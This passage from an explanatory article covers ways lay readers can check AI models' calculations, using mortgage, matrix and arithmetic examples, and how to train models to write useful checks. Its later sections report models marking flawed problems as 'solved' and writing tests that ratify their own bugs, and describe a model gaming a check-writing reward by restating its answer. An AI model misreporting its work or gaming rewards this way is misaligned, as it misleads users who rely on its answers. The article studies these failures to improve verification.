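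Teaching students to check their answers seems to help. *Evaluation as a Means for Learning Physics* (Warren, 2005) describes activities that teach how, when and why to use checks such as special cases, along with a study that compared groups from two large introductory courses. In later results from this line of work, students came to understand unit checks and special cases much better, and this had a significant effect on how well they solved problems. Better problem solving doesn't necessarily mean that students caught a larger share of wrong answers, because the activities might have taught them more physics.

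It is less clear how much teaching people need. *Drawing physical insight from mathematics via extreme case reasoning* (Eichenlaub, Hemingway and Redish) concludes from a case study that novices can quickly learn to use extreme cases productively. Hofmann and colleagues, drawing on several classroom studies including White's, say that learning to use special and limiting cases takes sustained practice. Both may be right if working through a suggested case is much easier than choosing a revealing one. If so, a model could help by suggesting a specific case, such as "£100 at 10% a month, repaid in two payments", and letting the reader work out what should happen.

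### Putting the answer back into the problem

Substitution means putting the answer back into the problem to see whether it meets the conditions. The mortgage payment of £1,169.18 has to bring the debt to zero after exactly 300 payments. To test it, the reader adds interest of 5%/12 of the remaining debt each month and then subtracts the payment.

| Month | Interest | Loan repaid | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
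| 1 | £833.33 | £335.85 | £199,664.15 |
| 2 | £831.93 | £337.25 | £199,326.90 |
| 3 | £830.53 | £338.65 | £198,988.25 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 300 | £4.85 | £1,164.33 | £0.05 |

The last 5p comes only from rounding the payment to the nearest penny. The reader needs the rate and term from their own paperwork and an idea of how a loan works, but not the mortgage formula.

Three of the four faulty answers fail. A payment of £10,000 (A) would clear the debt in 21 months. A payment of £1,500 (B) would clear it with the 196th payment, almost nine years early. A payment of £1,074 (C) would leave about £57,000 owing at the end of the 25 years. But a reader who copied the term from the model and continued for 360 months would see the balance in (C) fall to almost zero.

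The test is also far more sensitive than the bounds in the previous section, which allow any payment between £833 and £1,500. Every £1 of error in the monthly payment changes the final balance by about £596. This sensitivity can make a correct answer look wrong. If a model rounds the payment to £1,169, the check will show the borrower still owing £107 at the end. That is less than a tenth of one payment, and a lender would add it to the last one. A model that proposes this check should therefore give the size of the balance to expect from rounding.

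Three hundred rows are too many to do by hand, but in a spreadsheet the reader can write one row of formulas and copy it down. A reader with only a pocket calculator can take 25 yearly steps instead, each time adding 5% to the debt and subtracting twelve payments. This version is less accurate because it charges a full year's interest on money the borrower has already paid back during the year. The correct payment therefore appears to leave about £7,700 owing, but answer (C) leaves about £62,000, so it still stands out as wrong.

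Answer (D) passes every version of the test. The payment of £1,169 clears the loan in 25 years at 5%, but the user's rate is fixed for only two years. Substitution tests whether an answer satisfies the equations, not whether the equations describe the user's situation. A reader who fills in the table using each month's rate from their mortgage offer might notice the problem at month 25, because the offer gives no fixed rate for that month. A reader who enters 5% once and copies it down 300 rows won't be prompted to check the rate.

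Eichenlaub and Redish describe a similar failure in a physics textbook. One problem asked for the volume that sweat occupies after it evaporates. The solution manual followed the book's four-step method, which ends with checking that the result has the right units, is reasonable and answers the question. But it calculated the volume the vapour would fill as a separate gas, when the vapour actually mixes with the air and spreads through a much larger space. Substituting this answer back into the gas equation would have wrongly confirmed it.

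An answer can also pass a substitution check but be incomplete or not the best. The number 3 satisfies x² = 9, but so does −3. If someone asks a model for the cheapest week of meals that meets certain nutritional targets, they can add up the nutrients to confirm that the plan meets them, but this doesn't show that no cheaper plan exists.

### Proofs that come with the answer

Certifying algorithms, which deliver a witness with each answer, can sometimes fill this gap. Suppose a program reports that 7 is the largest whole number that divides both 91 and 119. Substitution confirms that 7 divides both, since 91 = 13 × 7 and 119 = 17 × 7. To show that no larger number does, the program can add one more line:

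4 × 91 − 3 × 119 = 7

Any number that divides both 91 and 119 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 7, so it can't be larger than 7. The reader can check this with one subtraction and this short argument.

Some answers have no known short proof of correctness. Blum and Kannan's program checkers can still judge whether a program's output is correct, with a high probability of being right, by running the program again on other inputs. Apart from those runs, the checker must do much less work than the program, so that it can't just solve the problem itself.

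One of their examples can be restated with road maps. Two maps have numbers in place of town names, and a program reports that their road networks are different, however one matches up the towns. The checker secretly picks one of the maps at random, shuffles its numbers and asks the program whether the result matches the first map. If the networks are different, a correct program will always give the right answer. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so the program can only guess which map the checker picked. It will be right half the time, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

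### Casting out nines

Much older tests can check a long multiplication without repeating it. One is al-Khwarizmi's check, mentioned earlier and now called casting out nines. The reader replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until one digit is left. For 47 × 83, both factors have a digit sum of 11, which reduces to 2, so the product should reduce to 2 × 2 = 4. The correct product, 3,901, has a digit sum of 13, which reduces to 4. The wrong answer 3,904 reduces to 7, so it fails the check.

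The test works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The test therefore misses an error exactly when the wrong answer differs from the right one by a multiple of 9. If errors were random, that would happen about one time in nine.

Real errors are not random, and the digit-sum test misses any swap of two digits because a swap always changes a number by a multiple of 9. If a model wrote 3,091 instead of 3,901, the digits would still add up to 13 and the last digit would still be 1, so the answer would pass both the digit-sum and last-digit tests. A rough estimate would expose the error, since 50 × 80 is 4,000.

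### Freivalds' test

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a similar shortcut for checking the multiplication of matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose one table lists how many loaves and cheeses each of two customers buys, and another lists their prices in two shops. The product of the two tables shows what each customer would pay in each shop.

Anna buys one loaf and two cheeses, and Ben buys three loaves and four cheeses. A loaf costs £2 in shop X and £3 in shop Y, and a cheese costs £5 in X and £4 in Y. A model reports these bills:

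| | Shop X | Shop Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | £12 | £11 |
| Ben | £26 | £27 |

To run Freivalds' test, the reader tosses a coin for each shop to decide whether to include it. Suppose both shops are in. The reader adds their prices together, which gives £5 for a loaf and £9 for a cheese. At these combined prices, Anna's shopping costs £5 + £18 = £23, which matches her two bills of £12 and £11. Ben's costs £15 + £36 = £51, but his bills add up to £53, so the table contains an error. (Ben's bill in shop Y should be £25.)

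If the coins had selected only shop X, or neither shop, the reader would have missed the mistake. In general, a correct table always passes, and each round of coin tosses catches a wrong one at least half the time. Ben's bill in shop Y shows why. Once the coins for all the other shops have landed, including Y or leaving it out changes the total error in Ben's row by £2, so the errors can cancel in at most one of the two cases. The same reasoning applies to any wrong bill. Each further round at least halves the chance of missing a wrong table, so after 20 rounds it is below one in a million.

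The test saves no work with two shops, but it saves more as the tables grow. If both tables have n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. A round of Freivalds' test takes about n² steps, because it replaces all the price columns with one combined column. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, a round takes a few million steps instead of a billion.

Mathematicians long wondered how fast matrix multiplication could get. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81 operations, and that by 2024 others had brought this down to about n^2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method that takes about n^2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out an explicit algorithm.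 In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

The November result matters for checking because many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2, in which case multiplying two tables would have taken hardly more work than checking the product. With an exponent of 2.25, checking takes less work than multiplying for large enough tables, by a factor that grows roughly as n^0.25. This factor grows slowly, increasing tenfold when a table has 10,000 times as many rows and columns. In practice the advantage is usually bigger, because the new method is of theoretical interest and everyday software still uses methods whose work grows at a rate much closer to n³.

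OpenAI wrote its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Readers still have to compare the statement that the computer verified with the one they care about, much as the borrower in (D) has to compare the model's assumptions with the mortgage offer. Maier compared the two statements and found a small difference. The Lean statement covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, whereas the main theorem in OpenAI's paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent, at least for number systems with infinitely many numbers.

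## How much a passed check is worth

The correct mortgage payment passes every check described so far, but so does answer (D), so a pass can't prove an answer right. How much confidence it should give a reader depends on three numbers:

- p, the chance that the answer was right before anyone checked it;
- d, the check's detection rate, or the share of wrong answers it catches;
- a, its false-alarm rate, or the share of right answers it rejects.

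In 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A check with d = 0.5 and a = 0.05 fails half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, so 855 right answers and 50 wrong ones pass. Of these 905 answers, 94.5% are right. The other 95 answers fail, and 50 of them (about 53%) are wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result for any values. The share of all answers that are right and pass is p(1 − a), and the share that are wrong and pass is (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance that an answer is right, given that it passed, is therefore

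p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

By the same reasoning, the chance that an answer is wrong, given that it failed, is

(1 − p)d / [(1 − p)d + pa]

A sham check never fails, so d and a are both zero. The first formula then gives p, which means the reader has learned nothing. For the check with d = 0.5 and a = 0.05, the results depend heavily on the model:

| Right before the check | Right, given a pass | Wrong, given a failure |
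|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.5% | 91% |
| 80% | 88.4% | 71% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 53% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 9% |

With a good model, a pass roughly halves the chance of an error, because the check removes half the wrong answers and few of the right ones. The meaning of a failure depends much more on how accurate the model is. When the model is right 99% of the time, a reader who threw away every failed answer would discard about ten right answers for every wrong one. A failure still raises the chance of an error from 1% to 9%, so the answer is worth rechecking. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5% or lower for at least half of the failures to be real errors. The mortgage bounds can meet this limit, since a correct payment falls outside them only if the reader makes a mistake or the loan is unusual.

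Readers rarely know p for their own question, and p varies widely. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on exam-style engineering problems. The two best scored almost 99% and the weakest 81%. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations in October 2025, and they got only 45% to 63% right. The marking was very strict about rounding, and newer models would probably do better.

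The values of d and a here are illustrative. Few studies appear to have measured these checks directly with lay readers, and both rates depend on the check and the person running it.

### Combining checks

Two independent checks that each catch half of all errors together catch 75%, because the second catches half of what the first missed. If the model is right 90% of the time, an answer that passes both checks is right about 97% of the time. The second check also adds false alarms, so almost 10% of right answers now fail at least one check.

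If two checks each catch 50% of errors and both miss the same ones, together they still catch only 50%, and passing the second adds no confidence. If the errors they miss don't overlap at all, together they catch every error.

Long addition comes close to this ideal. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of how leading models add long numbers, found two common mistakes. The model shifts one number sideways, or it gets a carry wrong in a borderline case, such as carrying a 1 when two digits add up to only 9. These mistakes account for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

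A rough estimate and a digit-sum test can catch different errors. The correct total of 352 + 417 is 769, and rounding to 350 + 400 gives an estimate of 750. A stray carry changes the total to 779, which is still close to the estimate but fails the digit-sum test, because that test catches any single wrong carry. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 3,520 + 417 = 3,937. This passes the digit-sum test, since adding a zero doesn't change a number's digit sum, but it is about five times the estimate.

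Two failures are also much stronger evidence than one. If a model is right 99% of the time, an answer that fails one check is wrong 9% of the time, and one that fails two independent checks is wrong about half the time.

People often check an answer by asking a second model, but models tend to fail on the same questions. In Herambourg and colleagues' test, the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT-5 had a correlation of 0.38, the lowest of any pair. That implies Gemini failed on about 55% of the problems ChatGPT-5 got wrong, compared with 37% of all problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest correlation, 0.65, which implies DeepSeek failed on about 77% of the problems Claude got wrong, compared with 48% of all problems. Two models that are both wrong may still give different answers, which would alert the reader.

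### The four faulty mortgage answers

| Faulty answer | Units | Bounds | Simple and limiting cases | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) £10,000: yearly rate used as monthly | Fails if the working says "per year" | Fails | Fails for an endless loan, passes with no interest | Fails |
| (B) £1,500: interest on the full loan throughout | Passes | Fails if the bound is "less than £1,500" | Fails for a loan with two payments, passes three easier cases | Fails |
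| (C) £1,074: 30 years instead of 25 | Passes | Passes the simple bounds, fails the narrower one of £1,083 | Fails with no interest if the reader knows the term | Fails if the reader stops after 300 months |
| (D) £1,169: rate fixed for only two years | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes unless the reader enters each month's rate from the offer |

Substitution catches every error that the other checks catch, so on these four answers the other checks add nothing to the detection rate. They are still useful because they take less work. A reader can try the bounds first and build the 300-row spreadsheet only if the answer passes.

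Several results in the table include an "if" because they depend on how carefully the reader checks. A careless reader might accept £1,500 as "within the range", try only the case with no interest, and copy the term from the model's answer. That reader would catch (A) with the bounds and (B) with substitution, but (C) would pass all four checks because of the copied term. A careful reader would also catch (C) and might catch (D).

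These answers illustrate different kinds of mistake, so three out of four is not an estimate of how often the checks work. To estimate that, we need to know which mistakes models actually make.

### Mistakes in everyday calculations

Herambourg and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that makes online calculators, sorted the chatbots' wrong answers by type. Rounding errors made up 34.7%, calculation errors 33.4%, wrong formulas 13.4%, wrong assumptions 11.8% and wrong inputs 4.7%.

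Most of the rounding errors probably don't matter to readers. An answer counted as right only if it matched the calculator's displayed digits, so Gemini was marked wrong for giving a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9. A sanity check would miss an error this small.

Without the rounding errors, about half of the remaining mistakes are calculation errors, a fifth are wrong formulas, and a little under a fifth are wrong assumptions. If checks caught every error of calculation, formula or input, they would catch 79% of these mistakes. The true figure must be lower, as some of the published examples show:

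| Question | Right answer | Chatbot's answer | A quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lost in a resistor, in a circuit with 12 volts and 5 milliamps | 42 mW | 294 mW | The whole circuit uses only 12 × 5 = 60 mW |
| Area of a six-pointed star with 5 cm sides | 129.9 cm² | 21.65 cm² | A 5 cm square (25 cm²) fits inside the star |
| $50,000 after 18 months at 5%, compounded weekly | $53,892.27 | $53,908.65 | Even daily compounding gives only about $53,894 |
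| Odds of matching 5 of 6 lottery balls drawn from 76 | 1 in 520,521 | 1 in 401,397 | None |
| Adult weight of a puppy that weighs 3 kg at six weeks | 57 lb | 26 lb | None, unless the reader knows the breed |

Three of the five answers violate a bound that can be worked out in one line. But such a bound is much easier to think of when you already know the answer is wrong, and the one for the resistor requires knowing that volts times amps gives watts.

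Another example casts some doubt on the categories, because some errors that look like bad arithmetic may come from different assumptions. Someone with $40,000 in savings adds $500 a month for 32 years and earns 7% a year. The reference answer is $1,009,920, and Grok 4 gave $1,056,211. Herambourg and colleagues point to a mistake in compounding the initial $40,000, but that mistake changes the answer by only about $48. Adding each year's $6,000 at the start of the year instead of the end produces the whole $46,292 gap. A reader who adds $500 every month in a spreadsheet would get about $1,031,000, which matches neither answer.

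Calculation errors were also the most common kind in Gull and colleagues' study, where three engineering experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. The majority attributed 87 answers to calculation errors, 23 to a wrong formula or principle, and 13 to a wrong setup or assumption. Units were not the main problem in any of the answers.

### Mistakes about rules and conditions

Exam problems usually state everything the solver needs, but the errors differ when an answer depends on a contract or a set of rules. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked models about real credit card agreements and examined 50 wrong answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The model used the wrong formula or rule in 35, missed a condition in 27 and made an arithmetic error in 7, with some answers containing several faults. *SAHM* (2026),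 a test of Arabic financial questions, traced 70% of GPT-5's accounting errors to misunderstood or confused concepts and 20% to calculation.

One of the credit card agreements sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater. On a balance of $500, a model that left out the $15 minimum would answer $10, which has the right unit and a plausible size. To catch the error, the reader has to apply the rule in the agreement to their balance.

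Rereading the question can also expose a missed condition in a mathematics problem. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) classified 582 errors, of which 185 were failures to understand the problem. In 53 cases the model ignored a stated condition, which a reader would have a good chance of noticing by comparing the answer with each condition in turn. In 69 cases the model misread a figure, table or chart.

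A condition that the question never mentions is harder to catch. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have several correct answers, all about Indian investment funds. One fund returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who bought the version with higher fees. A model that gives one of these figures without saying which version it means has made no numerical error, but the figure may not apply to the person asking.

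The same study gave three models a single, vaguely labelled figure that was not the one the question asked for. The models gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases, compared with 7 of 126 when they had all the candidate figures, clearly labelled. In one case, GPT-4.1 reported an inflow of money 2.9 times the true one, which would just pass a check that allows a factor of three. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 38 of 126 cases and mostly pointed out the gap or asked the user. Yadav and colleagues stress that their tests show how such errors arise, not how often.

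Outdated rules cause similar problems. In one of the study's cases, the correct tax on selling an investment is Rs. 26,145, and the rule that applied until July 2024 gives Rs. 23,516. A lay reader could not find a bound that separates the two. Medical formulas also change. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports that models sometimes used a different version of a formula from the one the test used, for example when a kidney function formula had versions from 2009 and 2021.

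### How far each check could reach

Units checks probably catch the fewest errors, since both sets of experts found almost no unit errors. But they can catch some errors that are classified as other types. For example, a units check can catch a yearly rate treated as monthly, the mistake in (A), which Herambourg and colleagues give as an example of a wrong input.

Bounds and rough estimates can catch errors of any kind if they are large, but many are small. The five best models in Gull and colleagues' test gave 126 answers that were fully incorrect under the marking scheme, and 38 of these were within 0.2% of the right value.

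Testing simple and limiting cases is best suited to catching wrong formulas, which made up about a fifth of the everyday mistakes, excluding rounding errors. The test works only if the model shows its formula and someone picks a case that exposes the error.

Substitution can catch mistakes in calculations, formulas and inputs, as well as ignored conditions. It works only when the problem sets conditions that the answer must meet, such as a debt reaching zero. A problem that asks for the area of a star has no such condition, so the reader would have to calculate the area again.

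A detection rate of 50% therefore seems possible for self-contained calculations, if the reader is careful, the checks are well chosen and small errors don't count. The rate is probably much lower for questions that depend on a contract, a tax rule or the user's circumstances. Suppose d were only 0.2, a were still 0.05 and the model were right 99% of the time. A pass would then raise confidence from 99% to 99.2%, and only 4% of failed checks would indicate real errors.

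The detection rate may also fall as models improve, if they stop making the mistakes that are easiest to catch. In Gull and colleagues' test, most of GPT-5.4 mini's errors without reasoning were in calculation, and letting it reason before answering raised its score from 85% to 97%. But calculation was still the main fault in 12 of the 19 wrong answers they examined from Claude Sonnet 5, one of the strongest models, so calculation errors have not yet become rare among wrong answers to exam-style problems.

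### Subjects where the checks don't apply

Many questions involve no calculation. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on common questions from American voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The results drew wide attention after the broadcaster NPR reported them in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate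 Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Legislators could have chosen many dates, so a reader can't work out the right one from what they already know. The reader could check that the deadline isn't after election day, but a date that is a week late would usually pass. The only good check is to look up the deadline on the election office's website, which takes a minute or two.

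Answers about history and law can also pass a check and still be wrong. A reader can reject a treaty date that falls before one of the signatories was born, but decades of other wrong dates would pass. A legal answer may be consistent even if it cites a real statute that has since changed or that applies in another country.

Numerical checks also can't show that something is missing. If an answer about a pension withdrawal gives the right amount but doesn't mention the tax, every check on that amount will pass. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested models on 121 personal finance questions. Saturn sells AI tools to financial advisers, so it has an interest in showing that consumer chatbots are unreliable. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the 17 current models got 43% right on average, under a standard that required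 every relevant figure, rule, warning and deadline. More than half of the failures were incomplete answers, including 18.4% that left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated guidance for 2.3%.

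## Getting a model to write checks that can fail

Few borrowers would think of testing a mortgage formula on a loan with two payments, so the model usually has to suggest the check as well as the answer. The simplest way to get checks is to ask for them in the prompt. A developer can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples of good checks. A more ambitious method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many checks, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

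Most of the evidence on these methods comes from software, where models already write tests. A unit test gives a program an input and states the output a correct program would produce. It works much like a special case. For the mortgage formula, the input might be £100 borrowed at 10% a month and repaid in two payments, and the expected output would be a payment of £57.62. But a computer runs unit tests, so they don't have to be short or easy to follow.

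### Asking for a check in the prompt

A model told only to "add a sanity check" may well write one that wrong answers would pass. A better prompt asks for a comparison that the reader can make with a calculator and their own paperwork, plus an example of a wrong answer that would fail. If the model suggested checking whether a payment is positive, its example would have to be a negative payment, which would make the weakness of the check obvious.

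Some useful rules come from prompts for writing rubrics, the lists of criteria that one model uses to grade another's answers. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) gives the model a better and a worse answer and asks for criteria based on the differences. Each criterion must contain all the details needed to apply it, so that the grader doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. The prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) guards against criteria that would reject a correct answer. If a trustworthy right answer is available, the model must confirm that this answer meets every essential criterion before finishing the rubric.

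It may also help to ask for the check separately from the answer. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some with loads or speeds beyond the point of collapse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could calculate the collapse load accurately, but when asked for a full answer, it rejected only 1 of 20 beams loaded beyond that limit. When the researchers made new designs and asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all of the impossible designs and none of the possible ones. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same on the beams.

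That question specified which limit to look at, so answering it was easier than coming up with a check from scratch. The newest models also seem to need that prompt less. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main tests, even when asked for full answers.

A model can also notice a fault but fail to make it clear. In an earlier study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that three recent models failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model mentioned the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as "solved". Someone who read only the label would miss the flaw, so a model that finds that a check has failed should say so right next to the answer.

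Rewording the prompt can have side effects. When the researchers let four models label a problem "flawed" and asked them to explain the defect, three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems. But three of the four solved fewer of the valid ones.

### Checks that repeat the answer's mistake

The biggest problem with all these methods is that when an answer rests on a misunderstanding of the question, the model's check may rest on the same one. Suppose the model that produced answer (B), which charges interest on the full loan throughout, suggests testing its formula on the £100 loan with two payments. That is a very good test case, but the model may give the expected result as £60. Its faulty formula also gives £60, so the check passes.

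Models often do this when they test software. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written and asked the same models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty program, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Both figures are low partly because the researchers left out the faults that were easiest to detect.

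Hiding the program from the models worked better than asking them to reason step by step, summarise the program first, or question their own tests afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own work and 4,374 when it saw only the task, but the smaller set detected more faults.

The problem was probably the expected outputs. Tests written from the task alone often triggered fewer of the faults, meaning they less often used an input on which the faulty and correct programs behave differently. They still detected more faults, which suggests that the other tests often had an input that could reveal the fault but the wrong expected output. In the mortgage example, such a test would use a loan with two payments and expect an answer of £60.

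*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured this more directly, using Java programs with real bugs and their corrected versions. A test counted as misguided if the faulty code passed it and the corrected code failed it. On average, 3.84% of tests were misguided when the model was given the faulty code, compared with 0.46% when it was given the corrected code. The share that exposed the bug was 2.98% with the faulty code and 8.51% with the corrected code.

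The models that wrote the largest share of useful tests from correct code also tended to write the largest share of misguided tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72), so more capable models were not safer. One possible reason is that a model that is good at analyzing code can also work out exactly what faulty code does, and then writes tests that treat that behavior as intended.

### Keeping the check separate from the answer

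The most direct remedy is to have the model write the check before it answers. A developer can also ask for the check in a new conversation that contains only the user's question. For the mortgage, the model would receive the loan, rate and term, and write its bounds without seeing the £1,500 answer or the reasoning behind it.

The model has to write its checks without seeing the answer, because repeating the question next to the answer helps little. In Konstantinou and colleagues' tests, adding the task description to the faulty program raised detection by only about 2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found a similar result when they had a model describe what the code was meant to do. Replacing the code with that description raised the share of tests that exposed the bug from 2.98% to 4.50%, while adding the description to the code raised it only to 3.17%.

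But a model that is given the answer can write tests that target its weak points. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) compared tests that models wrote from the task alone with tests they wrote when also given a faulty program. For GPT-4o, seeing the program raised the share of tests that exposed the fault and also gave the right expected output from 17% to 33%. This seems to contradict the other two studies, but Prasad and colleagues explicitly asked for a test that the program would fail. A model that treats the program as probably correct may be less likely to look for its faults.

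A developer could combine the two approaches by using separate requests. The developer would hide the answer when asking the model what the reader should expect, and show it when asking how the answer is most likely to be wrong and which check would reveal that. The model would then have to work out the expected result of the new check from the question alone.

Having a second model write the check gives limited protection, since models tend to fail on the same questions. It helps more if the second model can compare the first model's work with an outside source. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system for finding formulas in physics, one model lists the quantities involved and their units. A second model compares the list with stored records of physical quantities and can send it back for one revision. This can catch a mistake that both models would make from memory.

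Running the check as code prevents arithmetic mistakes. A model can write a short program that adds interest and subtracts the payment 300 times, so the reader doesn't have to build a spreadsheet. A units library stores each number with its unit. It would give an error if the program tried to add pounds to pounds per month, and it would convert 5% a year to 0.417% a month if the program requested a monthly rate. But running the code doesn't correct wrong assumptions in it. If the model uses a term of 30 years instead of 25, the program will run for 360 months and confirm answer (C).

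Repeating the calculation has the same limit. Prasad and colleagues had the model work out each expected output eight times and kept the test only if more than half of the results agreed. One model that used the tests to repair faulty programs fixed 37.5% of them with this voting and 26.2% without it. But a test based on a misreading will still be kept if the misreading appears in most of the eight attempts.

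None of these remedies helps if the question leaves something out. A user who doesn't mention that their rate is fixed for only two years will get answer (D), and a check the model writes from the same question won't account for the two years either. The model can still flag its assumption about the rate, for example by including a step where the reader looks in the mortgage offer for the date when the rate ends.

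### A reward for useful checks

Prompting depends on what the model can already do. To make it better at writing checks, a developer could train it as follows:

1. Collect problems with known right answers.
2. Create several wrong answers to each, preferably with mistakes that models really make.
3. Have the model write a check.
4. Apply the check to the right answer and to each wrong one. A program or a weaker model stands in for the reader and follows the instructions literally.
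5. Reward the model for the wrong answers that fail, and subtract a penalty for false alarms and another for the reader's effort.
6. Repeat over many problems, so that the model learns to write checks that earn high rewards.

This design combines known parts. The systems described below use most of them, but they train models to test software or examine proofs, not to write checks for lay readers.

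The reward can be written as

R = d − λa − μt

where

- d and a are the check's detection and false-alarm rates, as before;
- t is the time the check takes, in minutes;
- λ and μ set how heavily false alarms and effort count.

Suppose λ is 1 and μ is 0.02, so that a minute of the reader's time lowers the reward as much as a loss of two percentage points in detection. The table shows two rewards for each of five checks on the mortgage payment, based on rough guesses for the time. The first reward uses the wrong answers (A), (B) and (C). The second also includes the wrong answer £1,478, which a model would get by using a rate of 7.5% instead of 5%.

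| Check | Rejects | Right answer | Minutes | Reward | Reward with £1,478 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment is positive | None | Passes | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| All payments total less than £300,000 | All | Fails | 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| More than £833, less than £1,500 | (A), (B) | Passes | 2 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| More than £1,083, less than £1,500 | (A), (B), (C) | Passes | 5 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
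| Spreadsheet of 300 months | All | Passes | 15 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The sham check scores slightly below zero because it takes time and catches nothing. A check based on the false belief that borrowers never repay more than £300,000 does no better, because it rejects the right answer along with the wrong ones. Any check whose result doesn't depend on the answer has d equal to a, whether it passes everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss. When λ is 1, the two terms cancel and only the penalty for effort remains, so the model would score higher by writing no check.

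The value of λ should depend on how often the model is right. Let p be that share, C the cost of a false alarm and V the harm avoided by catching a wrong answer. The average benefit per answer, ignoring effort, is (1 − p)dV − paC. Dividing by (1 − p)V gives d − λa, with

λ = pC / ((1 − p)V)

If a false alarm is a twentieth as bad as accepting a wrong answer, λ is about 5 for a model that is right 99% of the time and 0.45 for one that is right 90% of the time. The second value would be dangerous in training, because a check that rejects everything would score 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 before subtracting effort. Keeping λ at 1 or above is therefore safer.

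The model could also cheat by solving the problem and writing its answer as the check: "the payment should be £1,169". This check is quick, rejects every wrong answer and passes the right one, so it would earn almost the full reward. But the reader has no reason to trust the £1,169 more than the answer itself. To prevent this, the scoring program could accept only numbers that appear in the question, that most people know, or that can be calculated from these in a few simple steps shown in the check.

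The developer could also show the model one of the wrong answers before it writes its check. If the model saw answer (B) and wrote "the payment should be about £1,500", its check would reject (A), (C) and the right answer, and the model would get a reward of about −0.33. This would penalise the model for copying the answer's mistake into its check.

### Choosing the wrong answers

A model trained on this reward will learn to catch whatever mistakes the developer puts in. In the table, adding one subtle error moves the spreadsheet ahead of the narrower bounds. If every wrong answer were as extreme as £10,000, the model could earn nearly the full reward by checking whether the payment is below £5,000.

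Mistakes that people plant on purpose are often too easy to fix. Prasad and colleagues had models debug one set of programs with errors introduced by humans and another with subtle errors that models had made. With the help of tests, the best model repaired 89% of the first set but only 45% of the second.

Wrong answers can also come from real users. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used 15,695 pairs of programming problems and incorrect solutions that people had submitted online. For a question like the mortgage one, the developer could collect wrong answers from the model being trained and update the collection as the model improves, so that the checks target its current mistakes.

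The answer key also needs to be accurate, because if it is wrong, the reward will favour checks that reject correct answers. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that rewarding one quality doesn't guarantee another. A test may run without errors and still be wrong about what the program should do. Similarly, a reward for clear, well-written checks could produce readable sham checks.

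### Models trained to write software tests

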